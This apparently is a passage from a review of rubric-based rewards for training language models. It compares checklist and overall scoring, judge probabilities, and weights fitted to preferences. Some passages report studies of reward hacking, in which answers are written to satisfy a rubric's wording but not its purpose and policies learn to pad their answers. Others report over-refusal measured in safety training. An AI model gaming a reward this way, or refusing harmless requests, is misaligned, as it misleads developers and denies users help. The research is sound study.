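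The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two are general tests of helpfulness. (The IFEval column uses the strict count of prompts with every instruction followed; on a looser count, checklists raised the score from 75.0 to 77.3.)

The comparison with the plain judge is the strongest evidence in this section for separate scoring. The same model did the judging in both cases, but training on its scores made the policy worse on all five benchmarks without a checklist and better on all five with one, though only barely on IFEval. The checklist wasn't the only difference, since the checklists also drew on sample answers and the programs helped with grading. But the title's claim about reward models is too broad. Checklists did better on the benchmarks made of explicit requirements, which are easy to turn into list items. Skywork did slightly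 better on Arena-Hard and far better on AlpacaEval, where much of what people like about an answer may be hard to list. Both reward models also predicted preferences better overall on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The checklists were especially weak on its safety questions, scoring 71.4% against Skywork's 93.0%.

How the checklists were made mattered here too. With checklists written from the instruction alone, the trained model scored 69.5 on IFEval, below its starting score, and 72.8 on FollowBench, although it did as well as the other version on InFoBench. The criteria in this study came from weak answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues got their best results from strong ones. Zhang and colleagues noticed that weaker answers tended to prompt penalties for obvious mistakes, while stronger ones more often led GPT-4.1 to split a complex criterion into parts. The two findings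 are compatible because a policy that still makes obvious mistakes can learn from those penalties.

The grading took about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five samples per score instead of 25 cut the time by more than half. The results were about as good on two of the three instruction-following benchmarks, but less consistent on FollowBench.

### Use by AI laboratories

Much of this research comes from companies that build large models or supply their developers. Meta's researchers developed Recursive Rubric Decomposition, part of the checklist study took place at Apple, and several of the people behind *Chasing the Tail* work at Scale AI, which sells training data. The policies in these experiments had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the results show that the methods work on small open models, but not how much a frontier model would gain from a rubric written by a weaker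 model.

Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, used rubrics on a much larger scale to train Kimi K2 (2025). According to Zhang and colleagues, the model critiques its own answers and weighs the criteria against its prior sense of what matters instead of adding up the verdicts with a fixed formula, so this is not purely separate scoring.

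## The case for one overall score

Moonshot's method for Kimi K2 avoids a fixed sum by having the model weigh criteria against its own sense of what matters. Supporters of overall scoring agree that a good answer has several distinct qualities, but they doubt that adding up separate verdicts can capture how those qualities combine. In the ibuprofen rubric, suggesting a different painkiller (C3) always earns 3 points. The suggestion matters most when the answer has failed to mention bleeding, because a user who follows it will talk to a pharmacist and probably hear about the risk anyway. It adds much less to an answer that already explains the risk well. No set of weights can express that difference, because a sum gives a criterion the same value whatever else the answer contains.

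Fixed penalties cause similar trouble. C5 deducts 4 points for saying that food removes the danger, which could put someone in hospital, and the same 4 points for naming the wrong enzyme as ibuprofen's target, which probably wouldn't. The same weights also have to suit different users, so plain language earns one point whether the user is a nurse or a frightened relative. Gunjal and colleagues, who tested both forms of scoring, gave every "essential" criterion a weight of 1.0 across about 40,000 prompts. They found fixed sums easier to control but sometimes "brittle".

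A rubric writer can add rules for criteria that interact, such as a rule that a dangerous claim cancels all credit. But the writer has to foresee each interaction, and a rubric with 20 criteria has 190 pairs that might interact. A judge that gives the whole answer one score can account for an interaction when it occurs, if it is good enough to detect it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some of the best evidence for this argument because it kept the criteria word for word and changed only how the judge scored them. Training on a weighted sum cut a small medical policy's score on physicians' held-out criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When the judge instead gave one overall score based on the same list, the policy recovered nearly 40% of that loss. The weighted sum therefore caused some of the loss, but most of it remained under the overall score.

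### With a rubric and without one

Without a rubric, the judge reads the prompt and the answer and rates the answer from, say, 1 to 10. With a rubric, it also reads the criteria and their importance, but still returns a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues used nearly the same instructions for both, but the rubric version included the list of criteria and told the judge to consider it "holistically".

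In the study by Viswanathan and colleagues, a judge without a checklist made the policy worse on all five benchmarks. That is evidence against rating without a rubric, but the study didn't test rating with a rubric in view. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a language model for a company's own requests, isolates the effect of showing the judge the criteria. The developers had a DeepSeek model choose the better of two summaries and measured its agreement with experts using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Showing the judge a checklist, while still asking for one verdict, raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.68.

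### Drawing a number from the judge

The simplest method is to have the judge write a rating and rescale it to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues did this with whole numbers from 1 to 10. The method takes little compute because the judge is called only once per answer and writes a very short reply, but the ratings are coarse. With 16 answers per prompt and only ten possible ratings, some answers must tie, and GRPO gives tied answers the same advantage.

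A finer score is available from the same call. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A judge that writes "3" may have given "4" almost as much probability, or almost none. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, average the possible ratings using these probabilities:

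expected rating = sum of s × p(s) / sum of p(s),

where s runs over the permitted ratings and p(s) is the judge's probability of writing s. The division is necessary because some probability goes to tokens that aren't ratings at all.

Suppose a judge rates answers C and D to the ibuprofen question on a scale of 1 to 5. C contains the false claim about food, while D states the risk and little else.

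| Answer | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.78 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 3.18 |

For C, the weighted ratings add up to 0.08 + 0.44 + 1.50 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 2.67 and the probabilities add up to 0.96, so the expected rating is 2.67 / 0.96 = 2.78. The most likely rating for both answers is 3, so a judge that always wrote its most likely digit would produce a tie. If the judge instead drew one rating for each answer at random from its probabilities, D would score higher 44% of the time, C would score higher 19% of the time, and the two would tie 37% of the time. The expected rating puts D ahead every time, as the readers in the example did.

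Viswanathan and colleagues approximated this kind of average by sampling 25 scores for each checklist item. Reading the probabilities gives the exact average in one call, but only if the judge writes its rating straight away. If it reasons first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning and could change on another attempt. On scales that go up to 10, some models write "10" as two tokens, so the probability of "1" covers both a rating of 1 and a rating of 10.

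Averaging over the judge's probabilities also adds little when the judge is confident. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem for yes-or-no verdicts, where judges give probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they add hardly any information to the verdict. The same would happen with ratings if the judge put 99% of its probability on one digit.

### Rubrics as Rewards

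Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI ran the best-known training comparison. They collected 20,166 medical and 20,625 scientific questions with reference answers from experts or stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from those answers, and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. The models were instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria per question and wrote 7.5 on average. About 13% of the medical criteria described pitfalls.

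The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model that Alibaba had not tuned to follow instructions. It trained for 300 steps with GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge. Separate runs used different rewards, including ratings with and without a rubric, a rating based on comparison with the reference answer, and separate scoring on four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of errors.

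The researchers tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the scientific ones on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues report these scores in the final version, from the ICLR 2026 conference:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| None (Alibaba's instruction-tuned version) | 22.7 | 35.0 |
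| Overall score, no rubric | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Overall score, reference answer in view | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Separate scoring, four generic criteria | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Separate scoring, rubric for each prompt | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Overall score, rubric for each prompt | 31.2 | 37.6 |

The order was the same in the July 2025 preprint, which used a 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench. The results were 0.249 for the plain rating, 0.298 for separate scoring and between 0.311 and 0.319 for an overall score with the rubric. The final version reports results on the full benchmark and keeps the subset for ablations. There, the overall score with the rubric leads separate scoring by 1.5 points, within the preprint's range of 1.3 to 2.1. It leads the plain rating by 5.7 points, a relative gain of 22%, which is slightly less than the preprint's lead of 6.2 to 7.0 points. In the final abstract, Gunjal and colleagues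 claim a gain of "up to 31%", which can't refer to these overall HealthBench scores and may come from one of the benchmark's five sub-scores.

The information given to the judge mattered more than the form of the score. On HealthBench, adding a rubric or a reference answer improved the plain rating's result by 3.4 to 5.7 points. Separate scoring with generic criteria, such as "contains correct information" and "fully answers the question", did less than half as well as the plain rating. This is another case of a poor rubric being worse than none, as with GPT-4o, whose accuracy was 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone.

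The comparison between the two forms is closer. HealthBench adds up separate verdicts with fixed weights, yet the policy trained on overall scores won there. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have known answers, but it has only 198 questions, and the 0.7-point lead there amounts to one or two of them. Badly chosen weights might explain the difference, though removing the weights lowered performance only slightly in the researchers' ablation.

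### Judges of different sizes

If overall scoring depends on a capable judge, it should be less accurate when the judge is small. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric makes up for this. They took answers that clinicians had approved for HealthBench prompts and had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, make each one worse, for example by removing a warning or inserting outdated advice. People checked that the new answer was worse. Judges of various sizes rated both answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted how often the approved answer got the higher rating.

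The rubric raised accuracy for every judge, and the smallest judges gained most. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less, but judges were still more accurate with them than with no rubric. The final version uses 3,027 pairs instead of the preprint's 4,203 because it leaves out the prompts reserved for ablations.

This test probably makes rubrics look better than they are. A rubric written from a model answer lists what that answer contains, and the worse versions were often made by deleting parts of it. In those cases the judge only has to notice that a listed item is missing. Two natural answers with different strengths are harder to compare, and the test included no such comparisons.

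The researchers also trained policies with four different judges. The rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini, from 25.4% to 26.2% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and from 24.9% to only 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one. It helped the weakest judge most. But the 7-billion-parameter judge with a rubric produced a better policy than the two larger Qwen judges did, which suggests that scores vary by a point or two between runs by chance. Overall scoring's 1.5-point lead over separate scoring on HealthBench is about that size.

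### Do separate criteria bring a judge closer to people?

All the judges in the size tests gave overall scores, so those tests can't say whether splitting the question would have brought the judges closer to people. Huynh and colleagues tested this directly, with GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as judges. They used two kinds of material that people had already graded both ways:

- Essays by American school students on three tasks. Task 1 asked for an opinion, and tasks 4 and 6 asked about a text. Each essay had an overall grade from one dataset and separate grades for qualities such as organization and word choice from another.
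- Answers by five language models to 50 instructions. Three experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 and also answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description.

The researchers computed expected ratings for both judges and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores. This makes sense because judges often use a narrower part of the scale than people do.

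Separate criteria appeared to help GPT-4o on the opinion essays. Its overall grades agreed with people's at a tau of 0.437. On individual qualities, with three graded examples and some background added to the instructions, agreement was between 0.472 and 0.554. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting the rubric made the judge's work easier because the overall rubric for this task was unusually complex. On the other two tasks, which had simpler overall rubrics, GPT-4o did better on some qualities than on the overall grade and worse on others. But Llama's results on the opinion essays weaken this explanation, because with the same complex rubric it reached 0.576 overall, higher than on any separate quality.

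On instruction following, GPT-4o's overall ratings agreed with the experts' at 0.536. Its answers to the separate questions agreed at 0.464 when each question had its own call, and at 0.167 when one call covered them all. In the combined calls, both judges leaned heavily towards "yes". This is direct evidence that verdicts given together can bias one another. The effect was much smaller on essays, where GPT-4o did better with separate calls on 8 of 13 qualities and Llama did better on 12.

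The tau of 0.464 understates how well separate questions worked, because the experts answered yes or no, which creates many ties, while the judge gave probabilities. If experts answer "yes" 80% of the time, even a judge that ranks every "yes" above every "no" gets a tau of only 0.57. It is fairer to compare both forms of scoring with people's overall ratings. Huynh and colleagues report those figures too, and the table below uses the best version of each form.

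| Material | GPT-4o, overall score | GPT-4o, criteria combined | Llama, overall score | Llama, criteria combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, task 1 | 0.437 | 0.401 | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| Essays, task 4 | 0.695 | 0.682 | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| Essays, task 6 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| Instruction following | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

Overall scoring wins six of the eight comparisons, ties one and narrowly loses one. But on the essays, Huynh and colleagues combined the criteria using a very strict rule, *Pareto dominance*, which counts one essay as better than another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. They chose this rule because the two essay datasets cover somewhat different qualities, and any weights would have been arbitrary.

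The rule leaves four of the ten pairs of ibuprofen answers undecided. It ranks A above the other four answers, and B above D and E. It can't order B and C, because B avoids the false claim but C lists the warning signs. It also can't order C and D, C and E, or D and E. Even with perfect verdicts, it could agree with people on at most six pairs. It makes no mistakes on those six, and it avoids the weighted sum's error of putting C above D, but it leaves too many pairs undecided to get a high score. Huynh and colleagues call the results a lower bound, so the small differences on essay tasks 4 and 6 are weak evidence about which form is better.

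The strict rule can't explain the result on instruction following, where the gap is largest, because the score there was the proportion of "yes" answers. The experts' own answers to the questions, combined in the same way, agreed with their overall ratings at only about 0.53. So the main problem is the checklist rather than the judge. Either the questions leave out something the experts cared about, or counting them equally gives the wrong emphasis. GPT-4o's overall rating predicted the experts' overall ratings about as well as the experts' own checklists did.

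Giving the judge more examples did not always help. On the essays, adding three examples and background to the separate-call instructions improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 qualities but lowered Llama's on most qualities for task 1. For overall essay grades, GPT-4o did worse on tasks 1 and 4 and better on task 6 when the original 10 to 18 examples were cut to three. On instruction following, three examples raised agreement for overall ratings from 0.536 to 0.585 with GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 with Llama, though neither change was statistically significant.

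Disagreement among the experts made a larger difference than any of these edits. When all three experts gave an answer the same overall rating, GPT-4o without examples agreed with them at 0.792. The figure fell to 0.559 when two of the three agreed and to 0.220 when all three differed.

Some evidence for splitting concerns agreement between judges, which is easier to measure than agreement with people. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replacing free ratings with a fixed checklist raised the rank correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The benchmark hasn't yet compared those scores with experts' judgments. That comparison matters because in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), splitting rubrics into narrower criteria and clarifying them without human labels increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with people. A clearer rubric may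 just make judges more likely to share the same misreading.

### Choosing between the two forms

Training can expose problems that don't show up when a judge grades a fixed set of answers. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts unchanged and tried several weightings and a hierarchical way of combining them, but found no consistent gain. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the way of combining criteria mattered a great deal. Both results can hold because training pushes a policy toward answers that score well, including kinds that were rare before, such as a long answer with an urgent warning hidden deep inside it. A formula that ranks ordinary answers well enough can still fail on the answers that training encourages.

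Scoring each criterion separately clearly beat an overall rating without a rubric in the checklist study and in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. It hasn't clearly beaten an overall rating from a judge that sees a good rubric, and it did worse on instruction following. An overall score therefore looks like the better choice when one serious failure should outweigh many small successes, as in medical advice, and the judge knows the subject well enough to spot that failure. Separate scoring makes more sense when the instructions for an overall score would be too complicated for the judge, or when a program can check some criteria exactly. Huynh and colleagues used GPT-4o and a Llama model from 2024, and Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, so current judges may well be better at weighing criteria against each other.

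The main drawback of overall scoring is that the result is hard to inspect. *Prosa* (Malaquias, 2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian users' chats, notes that combining many qualities into one number hides the reasons for it and requires a strong judge. *SESSE* (2026), a method for replacing overall verdicts with smaller questions, adds that two judges, or one judge on two occasions, can disagree with no way to find out why. If one judge gives answer C a 7 and another gives it a 4, the cause could be the false claim, the technical language or a different idea of what 7 means. If the judges disagreed about C5, separate verdicts would show it, and a pharmacist could settle the question.

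Overall ratings also make problems harder to fix. Suppose the policy stops listing warning signs halfway through training. With separate verdicts, the developers would see the pass rate for C2 fall, and they could raise its weight and recompute every earlier reward without calling the judge again. With overall ratings, they might see the average slip from 7.2 to 7.0, or see no change if the policy had improved elsewhere. They could instruct the judge to give warning signs more weight, but they would have to grade the answers again to see the effect, and the new instruction might change how the judge treats everything else. The problem grows with the length of the rubric, because each criterion then has less influence on the overall rating. A weighted sum also dilutes each criterion, but developers still have the separate verdicts and can train on one of them alone.

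Developers can get some of the benefits of both criterion marks and an overall score. In one setup from *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, the judge marked every criterion and then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. On content-writing tasks, this raised agreement with experts to a kappa of 0.79, from 0.49 for the judge without criteria. When a verdict looks wrong, a reader can start by checking the marks, but they don't fully explain it because the verdict doesn't have to follow from them.

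## Learning the rubric from human preferences

Separate scoring and overall scoring usually start from criteria that somebody wrote without asking which answers people prefer. A third group of researchers thinks the preferences should come first, because people are much better at choosing between two answers than at explaining their choice. A pharmacist who reads answers C and D will probably pick D at once, since C claims that food makes the combination safe. But the same pharmacist can only guess how many points an answer should lose for a false claim compared with a missing list of warning signs. Even experts' own checklist answers can predict their overall ratings imperfectly, as in the instruction-following test by Huynh and colleagues.

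On this view, a rubric is a theory about people's choices, so it should be fitted to data on those choices. A learned reward model is fitted to the same kind of data, but a fitted rubric is something people can still read.

### Fitting weights to choices

The simplest version keeps the criteria and infers only the weights. Each answer gets a verdict of 1 or 0 on every criterion, and its score is the weighted sum. As in a reward model, the difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer the first answer:

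probability = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅).

Here w₁ is the weight of C1, and x₁ is the first answer's verdict on C1 minus the second answer's. This is a logistic regression without a constant term, with the weights as its coefficients. The readers preferred D to C, and the differences for this pair are as follows.

| Criterion | D | C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: bleeding risk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
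| C2: warning signs | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C3: alternative | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C4: plain language | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C5: false claim | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With the handwritten weights, the sum is −3 − 3 + 1 + 4 = −1, so the formula gives the readers' choice a probability of only 0.27. The fit corrects this by moving each weight in proportion to its difference and to the error, 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. A step of size 0.1 lowers C2 and C3 from 3 to 2.93, raises C4 from 1 to 1.07 and moves C5 from −4 to −4.07. C1 stays the same because both answers mention bleeding.

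One pair can't show which of the four differences made the readers choose D, so the correction applies equally to all four. Other pairs help. For example, A and B differ only in the warning signs, so the readers' preference for A is evidence about C2 alone. The readers' full ranking (A, B, D, E, C) gives ten pairs, but these don't determine a single best set of weights. The weights 5, 3, 3, 1 and −8 put all ten pairs in the right order. Doubling every weight keeps the order and makes the predictions more confident, which lowers the loss, so the weights can grow without limit.

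*Regularisation* stops this by adding a penalty for large weights. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, added to the total loss over the ten pairs, the best fit is:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Fitted to ten pairs | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.88 | −0.88 |

The smaller scale doesn't matter under GRPO. The fitted weights rank all five answers as the readers did, but they give plain language more weight than stating the bleeding risk. This happens because C is the only answer with technical language and also the only one with a false claim. The data can't separate the two faults, so a penalty on squared weights splits the weight evenly between them. Training with these weights would push the policy strongly towards simple wording. Having the readers also rank an accurate answer full of jargon would solve the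 problem.

Logistic regression also gives a rough idea of how much data the method needs. A pair provides information about a criterion's weight only if the two answers differ on that criterion. With m such pairs, the standard error of the weight in an unpenalised fit is at least 2/√m, or 0.2 for 100 pairs and 0.1 for 400. If the answers differ on a criterion in a third of all pairs, a standard error of 0.1 requires at least 1,200 pairs, and more if verdicts on that criterion are correlated with those on others.

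In *PReMISE*, a study of rubrics at Amazon, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) fit this kind of regression to 1,000 pairs. They use scores from 0 to 10 instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and choose the strength of the penalty by checking predictions on pairs left out of the fit. That is a reasonable amount of data for a few common criteria, but not much for a rare one. In one rubric they examined, the average criterion applied to only 3% of prompts, or about 30 pairs in 1,000. With yes-or-no verdicts, the standard error of such a criterion's weight would be at least 0.37, which is larger than the fitted weight of C2 in the example.

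### Two systems from 2024

OpenAI used fitted weights to teach a model how to refuse. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues wrote short propositions about an answer, such as that it judges the user, mentions safety policy or contains an insult. They also defined three kinds of response: hard refusal, compliance, and soft refusal, which is for cases such as a user mentioning suicide. They classed insults and threats as unacceptable in either kind of refusal, and references to safety policy as undesired, a less serious fault, in all three kinds of response.

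A language model graded the propositions. The researchers then fitted linear weights to the grades so that better answers scored above worse ones in a set of ranked examples, and added the weighted sum to a helpfulness reward model's score. The rankings followed OpenAI's written policy, so the fit determined how much each lapse lowered the score but not what counted as a lapse. The main benefit was fewer unnecessary refusals. On a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with answering harmless requests, the trained model scored 97.1. A model trained on human safety preferences scored 91.7, mostly because it refused too many harmless requests.

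Hashemi and colleagues fitted the other system, LLM-Rubric, to ratings instead of pairs. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that a rubric with several dimensions can approximate human judgments. For each question in the rubric, a judge assigns a probability to every possible answer. A small neural network uses these probabilities to predict how a particular person would rate the text. Some of the network's parameters are shared by all raters, and others are specific to each rater. With nine questions about conversations with an AI assistant, LLM-Rubric predicted users' overall satisfaction on a four-point scale with a typical error below 0.5, about half that of the judge's uncorrected rating.

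Fitting each rater separately avoids averaging away real differences in standards, such as when one rater ranks C last and another ranks it above E. But a training reward has to be one number, so someone must still decide whose predicted rating to use.

### Learning the criteria too

Regression works only for criteria that recur. A criterion such as "Names at least two warning signs of bleeding" applies to the ibuprofen question and few others, so it will never appear in hundreds of pairs. If every prompt has its own rubric, the alternative is to use preference pairs to train a model to write good criteria.

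*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) begins by showing a language model a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The model writes "hard rules", which are explicit in the prompt, and "principles", which explain why one answer is better. In one example, the task is to give the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both are negative sentences, so the hard rule doesn't distinguish them, but the model's added principles about preserving the original meaning and structure do.

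The same model then compares the two answers again with the rubric in view, and Liu and colleagues keep the rubric only if the model picks the preferred answer. They use the remaining examples to train two 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other reads the rubric and chooses between two answers.

The two models learn separately, so the rubric writer never finds out whether its criteria help the judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add that feedback in a system called Rubric-ARM. It starts with a round of imitation like the one in *OpenRubrics* and then alternates between two stages:

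1. The writer stays fixed, and GRPO trains the judge. The judge earns a reward of 1 when its choice matches the recorded preference, plus a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.
2. The judge stays fixed, and GRPO trains the writer. A rubric earns 1 if the judge makes the right choice with it and 0 if not.

Training starts with the judge because early rubrics vary widely. Reusing one rubric per prompt during this stage keeps that variation from affecting the judge's updates.

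Both systems were tested on ten sets of answer pairs, most of them about following instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a separate column for HelpSteer3, whose preferences come from human annotators.

| Judge | Average of ten tests | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with its own rubrics, no extra training | 58.9 | 61.8 |
| RM-R1, 7B (better version) | 61.7 | 65.2 |
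| *OpenRubrics* | 70.1 | 67.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 69.8 |
| RM-R1, 32B (better version) | 74.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 70.6 |

RM-R1 is a judge trained to reason before it chooses. On average, Rubric-ARM slightly outperforms an RM-R1 model four times its size, but it scores almost 6 points lower on HelpSteer3. Its advantage is largest on prompts with explicit requirements, and checklists also did best on benchmarks of that kind.

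The averages also don't show how much of the improvement comes from better rubrics. Both projects trained the judge on preferences as well, and a better judge would choose more accurately even with the same criteria.

Xu and colleagues turn the judge's choices between two answers into rewards for training a policy. For each prompt, the policy first writes a reference answer by always taking its most probable next token. The judge compares each of the policy's other answers with this reference twice, once in each order. An answer earns half a point for each win, so its reward is 0, 0.5 or 1.

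### Testing rubrics against preference data

PReMISE looks for criteria that work across many prompts. A language model reads 1,000 preference pairs and lists 5 to 15 differences for each. The method then merges near-duplicates, but only when no answer could score high on one criterion and low on the other. In one dataset, merging reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, and 20 of the most common became the rubric.

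With this rubric, judges correctly predicted 65.0% of held-out preferences. The problem was that a difference between answers can be common even if people don't consistently prefer one side of it. For instance, many pairs differ in length, but the longer answer may win only about half the time. Roy and colleagues therefore kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, and accuracy rose to 68.6%. This filter resembles a crude regression that uses the direction of each criterion's effect but not its size.

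Roy and colleagues also tested five other methods for producing rubrics, and the results weaken the case for learning criteria from preferences. AgentEval writes its criteria from a description of the task, without preference data. Judges using its four-criterion rubrics reached 68.2%, only 0.4 points behind the improved PReMISE rubric. The other four methods, which learn from preferences, scored between 67.5% and 68.7%. The smallest of the three judges, with 32 billion parameters, did worse with the improved PReMISE rubric than with no rubric. Preference data clearly helped Roy and colleagues improve their first rubric, but AgentEval's short list of common-sense criteria worked nearly as well.

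Fitting preferences also did little to protect against answers written to exploit the rubric. Roy and colleagues had one model write answers meant to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose. An answer counted as a successful attack if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and another model confirmed that it violated the purpose. The success rate was 46.4% for the first rubric and 43.2% after selection by preference. Rewording the original criteria, for example by capping the score when a particular fault was present, lowered the rate to 36.0%. These rates are approximate, because people who checked the violations confirmed by the model agreed with about 73% of them. An ordinary set of preference pairs contains few answers of this kind, so it provides little information about how to score them.

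### Expert writing as the preferred answer

The quality of preference data depends on the people who supply it. Meta's researchers treat published expert writing as the preferred answer instead of asking raters. They announced the work in September 2026. The following month, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) described the method in full and explained the problem that led to it.

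In one experiment, a model wrote a replacement of about the same length for a section removed from a published computer science paper. Judges compared the replacement with the original in both orders. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges chose the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing of writer and judge. When GPT-5.6 generated a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time. A policy trained with these rubric scores as its reward would learn to move away from expert writing.

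The method improves the instructions for writing rubrics. An optimising model receives the current instructions, the score gap between experts and the model, and the examples in which the expert scored lower. It proposes a revision, and the cycle repeats. Li and colleagues ran seven rounds with 52 sections from 13 papers, holding out five of the papers for validation. On those five, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

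The early rubrics listed the claims, methods and results of the whole paper, so they rewarded introductions that included everything and penalised experts for deliberately leaving things out. The revised rubrics reward a section for serving its own purpose, selecting material carefully and using few words. This new standard corrects the bias towards coverage that *Eat Your Precision* predicts for rubrics made mostly of content items.

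A rubric could also learn to favour experts by detecting signs of machine writing that have nothing to do with quality. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because a rubric that only detected machine writing should have favoured all human authors about equally. Their lead over GPT-5.6 was instead 1.39 points when their papers were of high quality, 0.95 when medium and 0.37 when low.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on the learned rubrics. On a scale where the human originals score 10, the model's score rose from 8.1 to 9.6 for paper sections and from 2.8 to 8.2 for story continuations, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia sections. The score for papers is the lowest given by three learned rubrics, two of which the model had trained on. More than one rubric was necessary because the first round of training raised the model's score on the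 first rubric to 11.0 but lowered its score on the second from 10.4 to 7.0.

The training also changed the style of the stories in ways the rubric didn't detect. The average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. An extra reward from a program that measured such features brought the average down to 20.

Jason Weston, one of the project's leaders, claimed when announcing the work that his team had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence consists of 38 judgments. The researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18. For stories, the result was 19 out of 20. Coin flips would produce 16 or more wins out of 18 less than once in a thousand tries, so chance does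 not plausibly explain the result. However, the judges were the researchers themselves, and they compared the trained model only with its untrained version. Nobody tested whether readers preferred its sections to the experts' originals, or whether readers agreed with the low scores the learned rubrics gave other models.

### Inherited tastes and invented reasons

One of critics' two main objections to learned rubrics is that, like reward models, they reproduce raters' preference for length and polish. If raters tend to choose longer answers, criteria such as "gives a thorough explanation" will predict their choices well, and the policy will learn to pad its answers. Calling a preference for length "thoroughness" also makes it harder to notice.

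The raters may be models rather than people. For its science and medical prompts, *OpenRubrics* used two reward models to rank the answers, so those rubrics reflect the preferences of earlier reward models. UltraFeedback, one of its general sources, was also labelled by a language model. In the PReMISE study, regression on the first rubric's scores predicted 80% of UltraFeedback's preferences but only 58% to 67% of those in the three datasets labelled by people. It may be easier for one model to predict another model's preferences than a person's.

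The other objection is that a model told which answer won can always invent a reason for the choice, even if the raters chose carelessly. The filter in *OpenRubrics* is a weak defence because it tests most rubrics only once. A judge that chose at random would pass half of them, and a judge that could pick the winner without the rubric would pass nearly all.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives some support to this worry. It compares learned rubrics with criteria that experts wrote from the instructions alone. The comparison uses an F1 score, which combines the share of expert criteria that a rubric includes with the share of the rubric's criteria that the experts also wrote.

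| Rubric writer | F1, chat prompts | F1, instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenRubrics* | 22.8% | 32.2% |
| Rubric-ARM | 23.6% | 34.9% |

Rubric-ARM was 4.7 points better at predicting preferences, but its rubrics were hardly any closer to the experts' reasons and included slightly fewer of their criteria. Training on correct choices seems to have improved the predictions without teaching the rubric writer much more about those reasons. But the experts' lists are incomplete, so a criterion missing from them can still be valid.

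Supporters can answer the second objection fairly well. *OpenRubrics* shows its first model which response won, but the model it trains to write rubrics sees only the prompt, so that model can't tailor a rubric to a particular result. If its criteria still predict raters' choices on new pairs, they contain information about what the raters like, whatever the raters' true reasons were.

A learned rubric at least makes the raters' tastes visible, so someone who finds "gives a thorough explanation" in it can delete that criterion. Developers can also add the difference in length between the two answers to the regression as an extra variable, fit all the weights together, and leave length out of the final reward. If raters simply like long answers, the length variable accounts for most of that preference, which then distorts the other weights less. This correction is less reliable when longer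 answers also have more substance. Answer A is longer than B because it lists the warning signs, and if most pairs are like that one, the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of C2, just as it couldn't separate jargon from the false claim.

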